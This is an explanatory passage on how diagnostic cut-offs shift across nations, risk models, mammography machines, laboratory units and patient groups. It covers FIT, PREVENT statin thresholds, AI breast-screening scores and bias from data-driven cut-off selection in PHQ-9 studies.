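FIT cut-offs vary within the United Kingdom, both for people with symptoms and for screening. The table gives them in micrograms of haemoglobin per gram of faeces. The values for symptoms come from Cancer Research UK's *Using FIT to manage people with symptoms*, and the UK National Screening Committee published the screening values in January 2026.

| Nation | People with symptoms | Screening |
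|---|---|---|
| England | 10 | 120, moving to 80 by March 2028 |
| Wales | 10 | 80 |
| Scotland | 20 | 80 |
| Northern Ireland | 10 | 120 |

Northern Ireland was still using a cut-off of 120 in April 2026, according to Bowel Cancer UK's *Northern Ireland at a standstill* (2026). Until England completes its change, a screening result of 100 will lead to an invitation for further tests in some areas and be reported as negative in others. Modelling for the government predicts that after 25 years of screening people without symptoms at a cut-off of 80, England would have 867 fewer bowel cancer deaths a year.

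A negative screening result can be misread if the person later develops symptoms. The "negative" sample may have contained 100 micrograms per gram, ten times the amount that would justify an urgent referral from a GP in England. Mowat, Digby and colleagues (2021), in *Faecal haemoglobin concentration thresholds for reassurance and urgent investigation for colorectal cancer*, provide the data to estimate what the screening cut-off would miss in people with symptoms. They followed all 5,381 patients whose GPs in the Tayside region of Scotland obtained a FIT result in the first year of a new service, and identified 105 with bowel cancer through medical records and the national cancer registry.

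| Cut-off (µg/g) | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV | NPV | Cancers missed out of 105 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.1% | 49.5% | 3.7% | 99.9% | 3 |
| 10 | 86.7% | 79.4% | 7.7% | 99.7% | 14 |
| 20 | 82.9% | 84.5% | 9.6% | 99.6% | 18 |
| 50 | 74.3% | 89.2% | 12.0% | 99.4% | 27 |
| 100 | 69.5% | 91.8% | 14.5% | 99.3% | 32 |
| 150 | 63.8% | 93.3% | 16.0% | 99.2% | 38 |
| 400 | 53.3% | 95.5% | 19.2% | 99.0% | 49 |

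The table has no row for 80 or 120, but the rows on either side give limits for them, because raising the cut-off in the same group of patients can never reduce the number of missed cancers. A cut-off of 120 would miss between 32 and 38 of the 105 cancers, and a cut-off of 80 between 27 and 32. The cut-off for symptoms missed 14. A GP who treated a negative screening result like a negative test for symptoms would expect 13% of cancers to be missed, but a cut-off of 120 would miss 30% to 36%. England's move to 80 would lower that to between 26% and 30%.

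Even these estimates probably overstate the reliability of an old screening result, because they assume the patient had symptoms when giving the sample. A screening sample may be more than a year old, and the cancer may have been smaller then or not yet bleeding.

As in heart failure, the problem is hard to see from the NPV, which is 99.7% at a cut-off of 10 and at least 99.2% at 120, because only 2% of these patients had cancer. People with results from 10 up to 100 had a cancer risk of 2.7%, but someone who relied on the NPV at 100 would estimate that risk at 0.7%.

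Turvill, Turnock and colleagues (2021), in *The Fast Track FIT study*, found a similar pattern in 5,040 patients whom GPs in Yorkshire and the Humber had referred urgently for suspected bowel cancer. Raising the cut-off from 10 to 100 increased the number of missed cancers from 19 to 51, out of 151, and lowered the NPV from 99.5% to 98.9%. Clinicians and patients did not know the FIT results, so these could not influence who had which investigation. The study is therefore stronger evidence on sensitivity than the Tayside study, where GPs saw the results and investigated some patients because of them.

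### What happens to patients below the cut-off

Cancer Research UK tells health professionals that around 10% of people with bowel cancer will have had a negative FIT, and that about 99% of people with a negative FIT do not have bowel cancer. The 10% figure may be slightly low even at a cut-off of 10. The test missed 12.6% of cancers in Yorkshire and 13.3% in Tayside. *Diagnostic performance of a faecal immunochemical test for patients with low-risk symptoms* found that it missed 15.7% (eight of 51) in the South West of England. All three confidence intervals include 10%, so chance could explain the difference.

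The charity's page gives doctors in Scotland the same 10% figure, although the cut-off there is 20. In Tayside, a cut-off of 20 missed 17.1% of cancers (confidence interval 10.5% to 25.7%). The difference between the two cut-offs was only four patients, but a Scottish GP who relied on the page would still underestimate how many cancers are missed.

GPs do not follow the cut-off mechanically, which limits the harm. In Tayside, they referred eight of the 14 patients who had cancer and a result below 10, because something else about the patient worried them. Mowat and colleagues found no evidence that the delay harmed the other six. Anaemia was a useful clue, present in half of the 18 patients with cancer and a result below 20. In the South West, GPs referred 9.9% of patients with a negative result within three months, but only 74.1% of those with a positive one. The sensitivity of FIT is therefore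 a poor guide to the share of cancers that a GP service finds promptly, and may overstate or understate it.

### A cut-off adopted before its accuracy was known

During the COVID-19 pandemic, hospitals could carry out far fewer colonoscopies than usual. NHS England recommended a cut-off of 100 for urgent investigation of people with symptoms, and NHS Scotland recommended 400. Most of the evidence came from cut-offs other than the English one, and Mowat and colleagues wrote that its clinical performance was unknown at the time.

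A planner who applied the Tayside figures for the familiar cut-off of 10 at a higher cut-off could have overestimated how many patients with cancer the test would pick out. It picked out 91 of the 105 patients with cancer at 10, 73 at 100 and only 56 at 400. Patients below the urgent cut-off could still have a routine investigation, so the service would not necessarily have missed their cancers, but they would have waited longer. The figures cannot show how many patients were harmed by the longer wait, because they come from 2015 and 2016.

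Mowat and colleagues suggest using two cut-offs together, one for reassurance and one for urgent referral, with routine referral in between. With 10 and 100, the three groups in Tayside looked like this:

| FIT result (µg/g) | Action | Share of patients | Risk of bowel cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10 | Reassurance | 78.1% | 0.3% |
| 10 to 99 | Routine referral | 12.5% | 2.7% |
| 100 or more | Urgent referral | 9.3% | 14.5% |

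They also propose pairing a reassurance cut-off of 7 with an urgent one of 200, or 2 with 400. Both pairs keep the risk in the middle group below 3%, but changing only one cut-off in a pair can raise it above that. If a service reassured patients below 10 but reserved urgent referral for those at 400 or above, the middle group's risk would be 4.0%.

### Have negative screening results delayed diagnosis?

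The best direct evidence comes from *The contribution of a negative colorectal screening test result to symptom appraisal*, for which Barnett, Weller and colleagues (2018) interviewed 26 people in Scotland and England who had developed bowel cancer within two years of a negative screening result. Most had seen the result as an "all clear". Many did not think of the result when symptoms began, often because they did not suspect cancer and blamed haemorrhoids, a stomach bug or age.

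Some of those who did remember the result said it had led them to play down their symptoms and put off seeing a doctor. One woman, already anxious because her sister had cancer, told herself that nothing could be wrong "because I've had the tests". Barnett and colleagues found no strong sign that the result was the main reason for anyone's delay. Holidays and caring for a spouse also contributed to the delays.

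In a separate study, *Understanding of a negative bowel screening result*, focus group members thought a negative result might cause a short delay in seeing a doctor, though more often for other people than for themselves. They did not expect it to stop anyone from going if symptoms persisted.

These accounts are credible, but they cannot show how common such delays are. Only half of the patients Barnett and colleagues invited took part, and the study had no comparison group of unscreened patients. The patients had also taken an older chemical test, which UK programmes have since replaced with FIT. The older test did not measure the amount of blood, so nobody could have confused a value of 10 with one of 120. The word "negative" misled these patients, and a lower screening cut-off would not necessarily have prevented that.

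A GP could make a different mistake by deciding that a patient with symptoms does not need a FIT because a recent screening result was negative. *Guidance on faecal immunochemical testing (FIT) to help diagnose colorectal cancer* warns GPs against this because the screening cut-off is much higher. The mistake presumably seemed plausible enough to warn against, but the warning is not evidence that GPs make it, and Barnett and colleagues interviewed only patients. Cancer Research UK's *Differences between FIT in screening and symptomatic use* advises doctors to test people with symptoms whatever their screening result was. It also advises that someone whose test for symptoms was negative should still accept the next screening invitation.

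## Does the same cut-off mean the same thing in another model, machine or hospital?

Keeping to one cut-off prevents some mistakes, such as judging a patient with symptoms by the screening cut-off. But the same cut-off can still classify people differently if a hospital changes the model, machine or laboratory unit behind the score, or uses the score on a different kind of patient.

### A new risk calculator for heart attacks and strokes

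American doctors decide whether to offer a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, partly based on a person's predicted risk of a heart attack or stroke within ten years. From 2013 they estimated this risk with the Pooled Cohort Equations, a model that uses age, sex, race, blood pressure, cholesterol, smoking and diabetes. Guidelines advised considering a statin at a predicted risk of 5% and recommended one at 7.5%.

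The equations overestimated risk in most people, so the American Heart Association introduced a replacement in 2023. PREVENT (Predicting Risk of cardiovascular disease EVENTs) leaves out race, adds kidney function and uses more recent records from about three million patients. According to Guideline Central's *Dyslipidemia 2026* (2026), its estimates tend to be 40% to 50% lower than the older equations' estimates for a person with the same risk factors. The American Heart Association's *2026 Guideline on the Management of Dyslipidemia* (2026) adopted PREVENT in March 2026 and replaced a 2018 guideline.

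If PREVENT's estimate is 40% lower than the old model's, a PREVENT risk of 7.5% corresponds to an old risk of 7.5 / 0.6 = 12.5%. If it is 50% lower, the old risk is 15%. Doctors who switched to PREVENT but kept the 7.5% cut-off would therefore have raised the cut-off by 67% to 100% on the old model's scale.

In *Projected Changes in Statin and Antihypertensive Therapy Eligibility* (2024), Diao, Shi and colleagues estimated the consequences from a national health survey of 7,765 adults. The number of Americans who take a statin or qualify for one would have fallen by 14.3 million (17%), from 81.8 million to 67.5 million, but these totals include people who already take a statin or qualify for another reason, such as diabetes. The number of untreated people who qualified only because of their predicted risk would have fallen by 74%, from 19.3 million to 5.0 million.

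The American College of Cardiology's *ASCVD Risk Estimates Using the PREVENT Equations* (2024) also describes a projection that 17.3 million adults would lose statin eligibility. *Impact of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk Equations on Statin Eligibility by Subgroup* examined 36,430 primary care patients in Tennessee who were not on statins and found that eligibility would fall by 78%.

Diao and colleagues projected that reduced use of statins would lead to 77,000 more heart attacks and strokes over ten years, and 57,800 fewer new cases of diabetes, a known side effect of statins. Their headline figure of 107,000 heart attacks and strokes also includes the effect of fewer prescriptions for blood pressure drugs. The projections assume that about 40% of eligible people take a statin and that it lowers their risk by a quarter. American guidelines never made the change on which these projections are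 based, because the 2026 guideline lowered the cut-offs when it changed the model.

### Did the new cut-offs match the old ones?

Khan and Eaton, in *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*, set out the new cut-offs, which compare with the old ones as follows:

| Action | Pooled Cohort Equations | PREVENT |
|---|---|---|
| Consider a statin | 5% | 3% |
| Recommend a statin | 7.5% | 5% |
| Recommend a high-intensity statin | 20% | 10% |

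Guideline Central reports that a cut-off of 5% on the old risk model and 3% on the new one select similar numbers of American adults. *New ACC/AHA dyslipidemia guideline shifts prevention earlier, endorses PREVENT risk model* (2026), an epocrates news summary for doctors, instead describes the new 3% as roughly equivalent to the old 7.5%.

A long-running study of heart disease in six American cities allows a check. Saldivar Murphy, Hershey and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline on ASCVD Reclassification and Statin Recommendations*, applied both models to 6,098 people aged 45 to 84 who had no cardiovascular disease when they joined. Over about ten years, 366 of them had a heart attack or stroke or died of heart disease. The published counts give these figures:

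| Model and cut-off | People at or above it | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV | NPV | Events missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled Cohort Equations, 5% | 4,104 | 91.8% | 34.3% | 8.2% | 98.5% | 30 |
| PREVENT, 3% | 4,163 | 92.9% | 33.3% | 8.2% | 98.7% | 26 |
| Pooled Cohort Equations, 7.5% | 3,364 | 85.5% | 46.8% | 9.3% | 98.1% | 53 |
| PREVENT, 5% | 3,073 | 82.0% | 51.6% | 9.8% | 97.8% | 66 |
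| PREVENT, 10% | 1,330 | 46.2% | 79.7% | 12.7% | 95.9% | 197 |

The guideline's equivalence holds up well here. The old model's 5% cut-off and PREVENT's 3% select almost the same number of people, while the old model's 7.5% selects 799 fewer than PREVENT's 3%. The table also shows that more events are missed if the cut-off stays the same when the model changes. At 5%, the old model missed 30 events and PREVENT missed 66. If doctors had kept 7.5% with PREVENT, they would have missed between 66 and 197 events, compared with 53 with the old model.

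Two models can place similar numbers of people above their cut-offs while classifying many individuals differently. Between the old model's 5% cut-off and PREVENT's 3%, 278 people dropped below the cut-off and 337 rose above it. Between the old model's 7.5% and PREVENT's 5%, 506 people lost a statin recommendation and 215 gained one. Of those who lost it, 4.9% went on to have an event, compared with 5.6% of those who gained it, so the exchange barely improved the selection. The AUC does not show these changes. A version of it for events over time was almost the same for both models, at 0.730 for the old model and 0.727 for PREVENT.

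Even two versions of PREVENT can give different results at the same cut-off. The full version, which also uses two laboratory tests and the deprivation of a person's neighbourhood, put 50.4% of the group at or above 5% risk, compared with 54.0% for the basic version.

Saldivar Murphy and colleagues found only 50% to 64% as many events as the old model predicted. A predicted risk of 7.5% therefore meant a real risk of roughly 4% to 5%, close to the new cut-off of 5%. PREVENT was better calibrated, but part of that advantage may come from treatment. In *PREVENT and PCE Models for Estimating ASCVD Risk Stratified by Statin Exposure*, the old model came closer to the observed risk among people who did not take statins, and PREVENT's estimates were too low. A doctor deciding whether to start a statin needs to know the patient's risk without one. If many of the patients used to develop a model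 took statins, its predictions already include some of the drugs' benefit.

### Why millions more people now qualify

Several studies have since found that the 2026 guideline makes far more people eligible for statins, even though the table shows a fall. The largest estimate, in the American College of Cardiology's *Long-Term ASCVD Risk Drives Expanded Statin Eligibility By 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline*, is nearly 25 million more adults. This increase comes largely from a new rule, which now lets doctors consider a statin for people aged 30 to 59 whose ten-year risk is below 3% if their 30-year risk is at least 10%. About 16 million people meet these criteria.

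Spitz, Metlock and colleagues (2026) removed the guideline's changes one at a time in *Changes in statin therapy eligibility under the 2026 versus 2018 dyslipidemia guidelines*. Without the 30-year rule, the newly eligible group shrank by 66%. They found a total increase of only 11.2 million eligible adults, but their sample represented 77.8 million adults aged 30 to 79, whereas Diao and colleagues put that age group at 187 million. The University of Michigan's *More than half of U.S. adults now qualify for statins* gives a third estimate of 21.5 million. None of these totals measures the effect of the new model or the new ten-year cut-offs alone.

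### A software upgrade in Scottish breast screening

Scores can also change when the same model is used with images from a different machine. Researchers in Aberdeen tested Mia, an artificial intelligence (AI) system for detecting breast cancer, on 55,916 past mammograms from a Scottish screening programme. Mia gives each woman's images a score from 0 to 1. Its manufacturer supplied a cut-off of 0.1117, but had not evaluated Mia on the model of mammography machine that the programme used.

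At that cut-off, Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women for further tests, compared with the 5.0% the screening service actually recalled. Mia's AUC was 0.95, so it ranked the women well, and the high recall rate was mainly due to where the cut-off fell among their scores.

The manufacturer calculated a new cut-off of 0.2938 from a sample of the local mammograms. The monthly recall rate jumped on a different date on each of four machines, and each jump coincided with an upgrade of the machine's own software. The rate was 8% to 13% before the upgrade and 24% to 39% after it, although nobody had altered Mia. The first radiologist to read each mammogram was about as accurate after the upgrade as before.

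The manufacturer then set separate cut-offs of 0.2712 for the old software and 0.4319 for the new. The researchers compared the results in 45,444 women whose mammograms had played no part in the resetting:

| | Supplied cut-off | Reset cut-offs | First radiologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 21,929 (48.3%) | 5,896 (13.0%) | 2,446 (5.4%) |
| Cancers found, out of 303 | 298 | 277 | 261 |
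| Cancers missed | 5 | 26 | 42 |
| Sensitivity | 98.3% | 91.4% | 86.1% |
| Specificity | 52.1% | 87.6% | 95.2% |
| PPV | 1.4% | 4.7% | 10.7% |
| NPV | 99.98% | 99.93% | 99.90% |

With the reset cut-off, 16,012 fewer women had a false alarm and 21 more cancers were missed, or about 760 fewer false alarms for each additional missed cancer. The supplied cut-off would probably have been unworkable, since no screening service could easily examine half the women it invites. Even 13% is above the 9% limit in British standards for two radiologists working together.

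All three sensitivities include only the cancers that routine screening found. Another 138 women in this group had cancers that appeared between screening rounds, and Mia would have recalled 47 of them at the reset cut-offs. Across both kinds of cancer, it would have flagged 324 of 441, or 73%. COVID-19 delayed the records of cancers that appeared between rounds, so some may be missing.

### Three machines in Switzerland

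In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) show that the Scottish result was not limited to one product. They gave 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss screening programme to a different AI system, which scores them from 0 to 100. They chose one cut-off for all three types of machine by maximising the Youden index, and then a separate cut-off for each type.

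| Machine | Cancers | Flagged at 23 | Sensitivity at 23 | Own cut-off | Flagged at own cut-off | Sensitivity at own cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 74 | 23.5% | 90.5% | 37 | 12.9% | 87.8% |
| GE | 21 | 22.7% | 90.5% | 30 | 17.2% | 90.5% |
| Philips | 35 | 5.0% | 65.7% | 16 | 8.4% | 77.1% |

Images from the Philips machine received much lower scores. Among cancers detected by screening, the median score was 28 on the Philips machine and about 75 on the other two. A radiologist who had learned on a Siemens machine that a score of 28 was unremarkable could easily be misled by a 28 on a Philips machine.

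Separate cut-offs reduced the overall share of mammograms flagged from 18.6% to 12.7%, while sensitivity rose from 83.8% to 85.4%. However, the AI still missed eight of 35 cancers on the Philips machine, whereas two radiologists reading the same images had missed two.

That comparison is somewhat unfair to the AI, because the study counted only cancers that screening detected or that appeared within a year. In *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025) found that radiologists' sensitivity fell from 93% to 54% when follow-up lengthened from one year to three. A short follow-up leaves out many of the cancers that radiologists miss. The short follow-up less readily explains why the AI did worse on the Philips machine than on the others, though with only 35 cancers, chance could account for some of the gap.

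### How the wrong sample shifts a cut-off

Resetting a cut-off means choosing which mammograms to set it on. Schurz and colleagues tested how much that choice matters, using Swedish screening records and three AI systems. They set each system's cut-off on a deliberately unrepresentative sample, so that the system would find as many cancers there as two radiologists did. They then applied each cut-off to the women it was meant for.

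| Sample that set the cut-off | Women it was applied to | Change in cancers found | Change in false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philips machines | GE machines | −13% to −33% | −39% to −78% |
| GE machines | Philips machines | +11% to +33% | +63% to +442% |
| Women aged 40 to 49 | All ages screened | +19% to +36% | +130% to +232% |
| All except women with the densest breasts | All women | +6% to +7% | +27% to +35% |

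The ranges cover the three systems. In the age result, the shift arises because all three systems were less accurate in women in their forties, so the cut-off had to be low to find the required share of their cancers. Among women of all ages, the same cut-off found more cancers but also flagged many more healthy women. For one system, cancers found rose from 4.1 to 4.9 per 1,000 examinations and false positives from 65 to 150, which is more than 100 extra false positives for each extra cancer.

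Women with the densest breasts made up about 3% of those screened. Leaving them out did not significantly change the AUC, but it moved the cut-off enough to raise false positives by about a third. A hospital that relied on the AUC to judge whether its sample was suitable would have missed the problem.

These simulations replace the radiologists entirely with AI, and the size of each error applies to these three systems in Sweden. With the Scottish and Swiss results, though, they make it hard to justify copying a cut-off from one type of machine to another without checking it.

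### D-dimer and its two units

The same test on the same patient can give different numbers if laboratories report it in different units. D-dimer is a fragment that appears in the blood when the body breaks down a clot, and doctors use a low result to help rule out a clot in the leg or lung. Some laboratories report the weight of the fragment itself, in D-dimer units (DDU). Others report the weight of the larger protein it came from, in fibrinogen equivalent units (FEU), which gives a number about twice as high.

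The usual cut-off of 500 nanograms per millilitre in FEU is therefore about 250 in DDU. A result of 400 DDU is equivalent to about 800 FEU, which is positive. A doctor who compares the 400 with the FEU cut-off of 500 will call it negative and may send home a patient who needs a scan. A doctor who makes the opposite mistake, and applies the DDU cut-off of 250 to a result of 300 FEU, will order a scan that the rule does not require.

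The gap between the FEU and DDU cut-offs grows with age under a common rule that raises the cut-off for people over 50 to ten times their age in FEU. For an 80-year-old, the cut-off is 800 FEU, or about 400 DDU. Both units can appear on a report as nanograms per millilitre, so the doctor needs to see "FEU" or "DDU" next to the number. The factor of two is only approximate because assays from different manufacturers vary.

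### When the patients are different

Sensitivity and specificity can change with the mix of patients, even if the model, machine and unit all stay the same, and Bayes' rule does not correct for that. Most tests detect advanced disease more easily than early disease, and give more false positives in people who have a similar condition.

Suppose a test is positive in 95% of advanced cases and 60% of early ones. Among people without the disease, it is negative in 95% of those who are otherwise healthy and 70% of those with a similar condition. Its overall sensitivity and specificity are averages that depend on who attends:

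| | Hospital clinic | General practice |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases that are advanced | 80% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 88% | 67% |
| Share of people without the disease who have a similar condition | 50% | 10% |
| Specificity | 82.5% | 92.5% |

If 5% of the general practice's patients have the disease, applying Bayes' rule with the hospital's sensitivity and specificity gives a PPV of 21%, but the true value is 32%. The GP would also expect to miss 12% of cases but would miss 33%, and using the correct prevalence doesn't prevent either error.

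Doctors call this the spectrum effect because it depends on the range of illness among the patients. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) explain a second way it arises in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*. Many diseases have no natural boundary. A person has diabetes, for example, if their fasting blood glucose is 7.0 millimoles per litre or more, and a measurement with some error most often misclassifies people whose true value is near 7.0. Where diabetes is rare, a larger share of the people who have it are only just above 7.0, so sensitivity falls, while most people without it are well below 7.0, so specificity rises.

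They give an invented example of a GP who wants a test for bacterial infection in patients with coughs and colds, 10% of whom have one. One study compared patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with people attending an orthopaedic clinic, and found a sensitivity and specificity of 97%. With those figures, a positive result in the GP's patients would be right 78% of the time. A second study, in the general population, found a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%, which would make a positive result right 50% of the time. The first study has a familiar design, which makes a test look good by comparing obviously ill people with people who have nothing resembling the illness.

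The direction of the effect can vary. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses in which sensitivity or specificity varied significantly with prevalence in only about a third. Patients can also differ in ways unrelated to prevalence. In one study of an exercise test for coronary artery disease, the positive likelihood ratio was 17.0 in people with lower blood pressure and 3.8 in those with higher.

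### The sepsis model in nine hospitals

The Epic Sepsis Model, which performed poorly in the Michigan study, predicted sepsis better in some hospitals than in others. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes an analysis of more than 800,000 patient visits to nine American hospitals between January 2020 and June 2022. The model's advantage over chance was smaller in hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more patients with cancer.

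The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick patients, who may have a fast pulse or abnormal blood tests for many reasons. Patients without sepsis then score higher, and their curve overlaps more with the curve for patients who have it. The model may therefore be most useful in hospitals where patients are less severely ill, but where there is also less sepsis to find.

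Nine hospitals are too few to separate the three factors, since a hospital that treats many cancer patients probably also has more sepsis and more patients with several illnesses. But the explanation fits the results from the Boston area, where the new version gave far more false alarms in the oldest patients than in the youngest. It may also help explain why four health systems needed such different cut-offs to reach the same sensitivity.

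### What can a local reset repair?

Moving the cut-off works well when the scores have shifted but still rank patients correctly. A unit error is the simplest case, because converting the number removes nearly all of the error. Mia's scores had also shifted, and new cut-offs reduced recalls to a level that a screening service could at least consider.

If a model predicts risk, statisticians can recalibrate its predictions, as Van Calster and colleagues did for ADNEX, and keep the cut-off that was chosen by weighing benefit against harm. A score that is not a probability can't be recalibrated in this way, so the hospital has to move the cut-off instead. It must then decide which measure to preserve, because a cut-off that restores the old recall rate may not restore the old sensitivity.

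Neither method can separate patients whose scores overlap, which may be the case for patients with sepsis and patients with advanced cancer. The Philips machine in Switzerland has the same problem, and Blum and colleagues suggest that some programmes may have to stop using AI on certain machines.

Local checks also need a lot of patients. The Scottish programme found about eight cancers per 1,000 screens, so a centre would need around 25,000 screens to collect 200 cancers. A small centre might take years to reach that number, and the manufacturer could upgrade the machine's software in the meantime. The Aberdeen researchers doubted that many centres would have the data or expertise, and proposed a national system for setting and checking cut-offs.

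Sampling can reduce the storage and computing needed, but the centre still has to find the cancers. Schurz and colleagues kept all 867 examinations of women with cancer from one year but only five examinations of healthy women for each, then weighted the results to restore the true proportions. These examinations, about 5,200 in total, gave nearly the same estimates as the full set of almost 41,000.

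A hospital can track the share of patients flagged without waiting for diagnoses, which is how the effect of the upgrade was discovered in Scotland. A sudden jump is a good reason to investigate, but a low, steady rate is only weak evidence that the cut-off works well. At the shared Swiss cut-off, mammograms from the Philips machine were flagged least often, at 5.0%, and a third of the cancers on them were missed. Blum and colleagues had set that cut-off locally, using the programme's own mammograms, but pooling three types of machine had hidden the differences between them.

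## How does picking the best-looking cut-off distort published accuracy?

The Aberdeen researchers tested new cut-offs for the breast screening system Mia on mammograms they had not used to set them. In many studies of medical tests, researchers instead pick the cut-off with the highest Youden index (sensitivity plus specificity minus one) and report its accuracy in the same patients. The reported accuracy tends to be too high, because this method favours cut-offs that did well by luck. Researchers introduce a second bias when they publish figures only for the cut-offs that performed well, which misleads anyone who later combines the studies.

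Some of the best evidence on both biases comes from depression questionnaires. The PHQ-9 (Patient Health Questionnaire-9) covers nine symptoms and is scored from 0 to 27. A score of 10 or more usually counts as positive and should lead to a clinical assessment. Researchers measure its accuracy against a diagnostic interview.

### Thousands of simulated studies

In *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) combined the records of 44,503 people from 100 studies and treated them as a complete population. Of these, 4,541 (10%) had major depression. The cut-off with the highest Youden index was 8, where sensitivity was 80.4% and specificity was 82.0%. The researchers then drew 1,000 random samples of each of four sizes, treated each sample as a new study, and found its best cut-off.

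In samples of 100 people, the best cut-off ranged from 2 to 21, and only 17% of samples picked 8. In samples of 1,000, it ranged from 5 to 11, and 33% picked 8. The table shows the average error in percentage points, compared with the true accuracy at 8:

| People per sample | Sensitivity at the sample's best cut-off | Specificity at the sample's best cut-off | Sensitivity at a fixed cut-off of 8 | Specificity at a fixed cut-off of 8 |
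|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +6.4 | +0.6 | −0.8 | +0.1 |
| 200 | +4.9 | −0.3 | +0.2 | −0.1 |
| 500 | +2.2 | 0.0 | +0.1 | 0.0 |
| 1,000 | +1.8 | −0.6 | −0.1 | 0.0 |

The second row is closest to real research, since half of the 100 original studies had 194 participants or fewer. The error almost disappears when every sample uses the same cut-off, so it comes from picking the best-looking cut-off in each sample and not from small samples alone.

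A clinic that adopts a study's cut-off of, say, 12 needs the true accuracy at 12, so these errors understate its problem. In the population, no cut-off has a higher sum of sensitivity and specificity than a cut-off of 8. The sum estimated from samples of 100 must therefore have exceeded the true sum at the chosen cut-offs by at least 7.0 points on average (6.4 plus 0.6).

The result is not a reason to replace the usual cut-off of 10 with 8. Levis and colleagues combined studies that used different kinds of diagnostic interview, and they recommend the original meta-analysis for clinical use. In that meta-analysis, 10 worked best in studies with semi-structured interviews, which they regard as the gold standard.

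The scatter matters because authors often treat it as a real difference between patients. Levis and colleagues cite a review in which 76% of 172 studies of depression questionnaires found a best cut-off that differed from the standard one. In 40% of those studies, the authors recommended their own cut-off for their population. The best cut-off ranged from 3 to 18 among the 100 PHQ-9 studies, but it varied as widely among the simulated samples, which all came from one population. Some groups might still need their own cut-off, but an unusual result from a small study is very weak evidence that they do.

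*Data-driven methods distort optimal cutoffs and accuracy estimates* (Bhandari, Levis and colleagues, 2021) had earlier reported much the same for the Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale, a questionnaire for pregnant women and new mothers. In samples of 100, the best-looking cut-off ranged from 5 to 17, and sensitivity was 7 percentage points too high on average.

### How luck gets into the estimate

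A sample of 100 people contains about ten with depression, so each of them accounts for about ten points of sensitivity. Suppose eight of the ten score 8 or more and one scores exactly 7. Lowering the cut-off to 7 raises sensitivity from 80% to 90%. If five of the 90 people without depression also score 7, specificity falls by less than six points, so the Youden index rises and the researchers report 7 as the best cut-off. In another sample, the lowest score among the ten people with depression might be 11. The best cut-off would then almost certainly be 11, with a sensitivity of 100%. Specificity is less affected because it is calculated from 90 people instead of ten.

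Leeflang, Moons and colleagues (2008), in *Bias in sensitivity and specificity caused by data driven selection*, describe the same mechanism using the ROC curve. In a small study, the estimated curve is above the true one in some places and below it in others, and the Youden index picks a point where it is above. They simulated a test with a true sensitivity and specificity of 84%. In studies of 20 people with the disease and 20 without, the median estimate of each was 90%. In studies of 200 people it was 86%, but more than a quarter of these studies still overstated sensitivity by over five percentage points.

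As a rule of thumb, they suggest studying at least 100 people with the disease and 100 without it before choosing a cut-off from the data. At a prevalence of 10%, this means recruiting about 1,000 people. Half of the PHQ-9 studies had 28 or fewer participants with depression.

The bias also appears in published research. Leeflang and colleagues found five systematic reviews that included both studies with a cut-off chosen in advance and studies that chose one from their data. The diagnostic odds ratio (the odds of a positive result in people with the disease divided by the odds in people without it) was 1.71 times as high in the studies that chose from their data, equivalent to raising sensitivity and specificity from 84% to about 87%. The size of the effect is uncertain because the confidence interval runs from 1.04 to 2.82 and the two kinds of study may have differed in other ways.

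Statistical corrections help, but some depend on assumptions that are hard to check in a small sample. Fitting a smooth ROC curve reduced the bias in the simulations. Assuming that scores were normally distributed worked well when that was true, but made sensitivity 2 to 13 points too low when the scores were skewed. PHQ-9 scores are heavily skewed among people without depression, most of whom score close to zero.

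### Cut-offs that follow the average patient

A cut-off chosen in a large sample may still not suit other patients. Cardiologists use peak oxygen consumption, the most oxygen a patient can use during exercise, to help decide who needs a heart transplant. The usual cut-off is 14 millilitres per kilogram per minute, but studies have proposed many others. In *Do Optimal Prognostic Thresholds in Continuous Physiological Variables Really Exist?*, Giannoni, Baruah and colleagues (2014) reviewed 33 studies that tested whether outcomes differed above and below a cut-off.

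Eighteen studies found a statistically significant difference, at cut-offs from 10 to 18. These cut-offs closely followed the average oxygen consumption of each study's patients (correlation 0.86). Correlations were similar for two other heart failure measures, BNP (0.86) and ejection fraction, the share of blood the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat (0.90).

A cut-off near the average divides patients into two groups of similar size, which makes a difference in survival easier to detect. The 15 studies that found no significant difference tested cut-offs about three times as far from their averages. A researcher could easily conclude from such a result that oxygen consumption does not predict survival, when the cut-off was too far from the average for those patients.

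Giannoni and colleagues then simulated 1,500 patients whose yearly risk of death rose smoothly from almost zero to 15%. They still found a "most significant" cut-off every time, close to the average for whichever patients they included. It would be near 2.5% in a group with yearly risks from 0% to 5%, and near 12.5% in a group with risks from 10% to 15%.

The Youden index behaves in a similar way, since for a well-calibrated model it sets the cut-off at a predicted risk equal to the prevalence. If risk rises in a straight line with a measurement, that cut-off falls at the average measurement. Two hospitals could therefore publish different "optimal" cut-offs because one treats sicker patients, even if the same measurement implies the same risk in both. The simulation shows that finding a significant cut-off is no evidence of a jump in risk. It cannot rule out a real jump somewhere, or show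 which cut-off for oxygen consumption is best.

### The results that authors leave out

A review can avoid some of these problems by comparing every study at the same cut-off, but only if the authors published results for it. Levis, Benedetti and colleagues (2017), in *Selective Cutoff Reporting in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, obtained the original data from 13 of the 16 studies in a published review of the PHQ-9. Eleven had published results at the standard cut-off of 10, but only three to six had published results at any other cut-off. The researchers combined the published results, then repeated the analysis using data from every participant at every cut-off.

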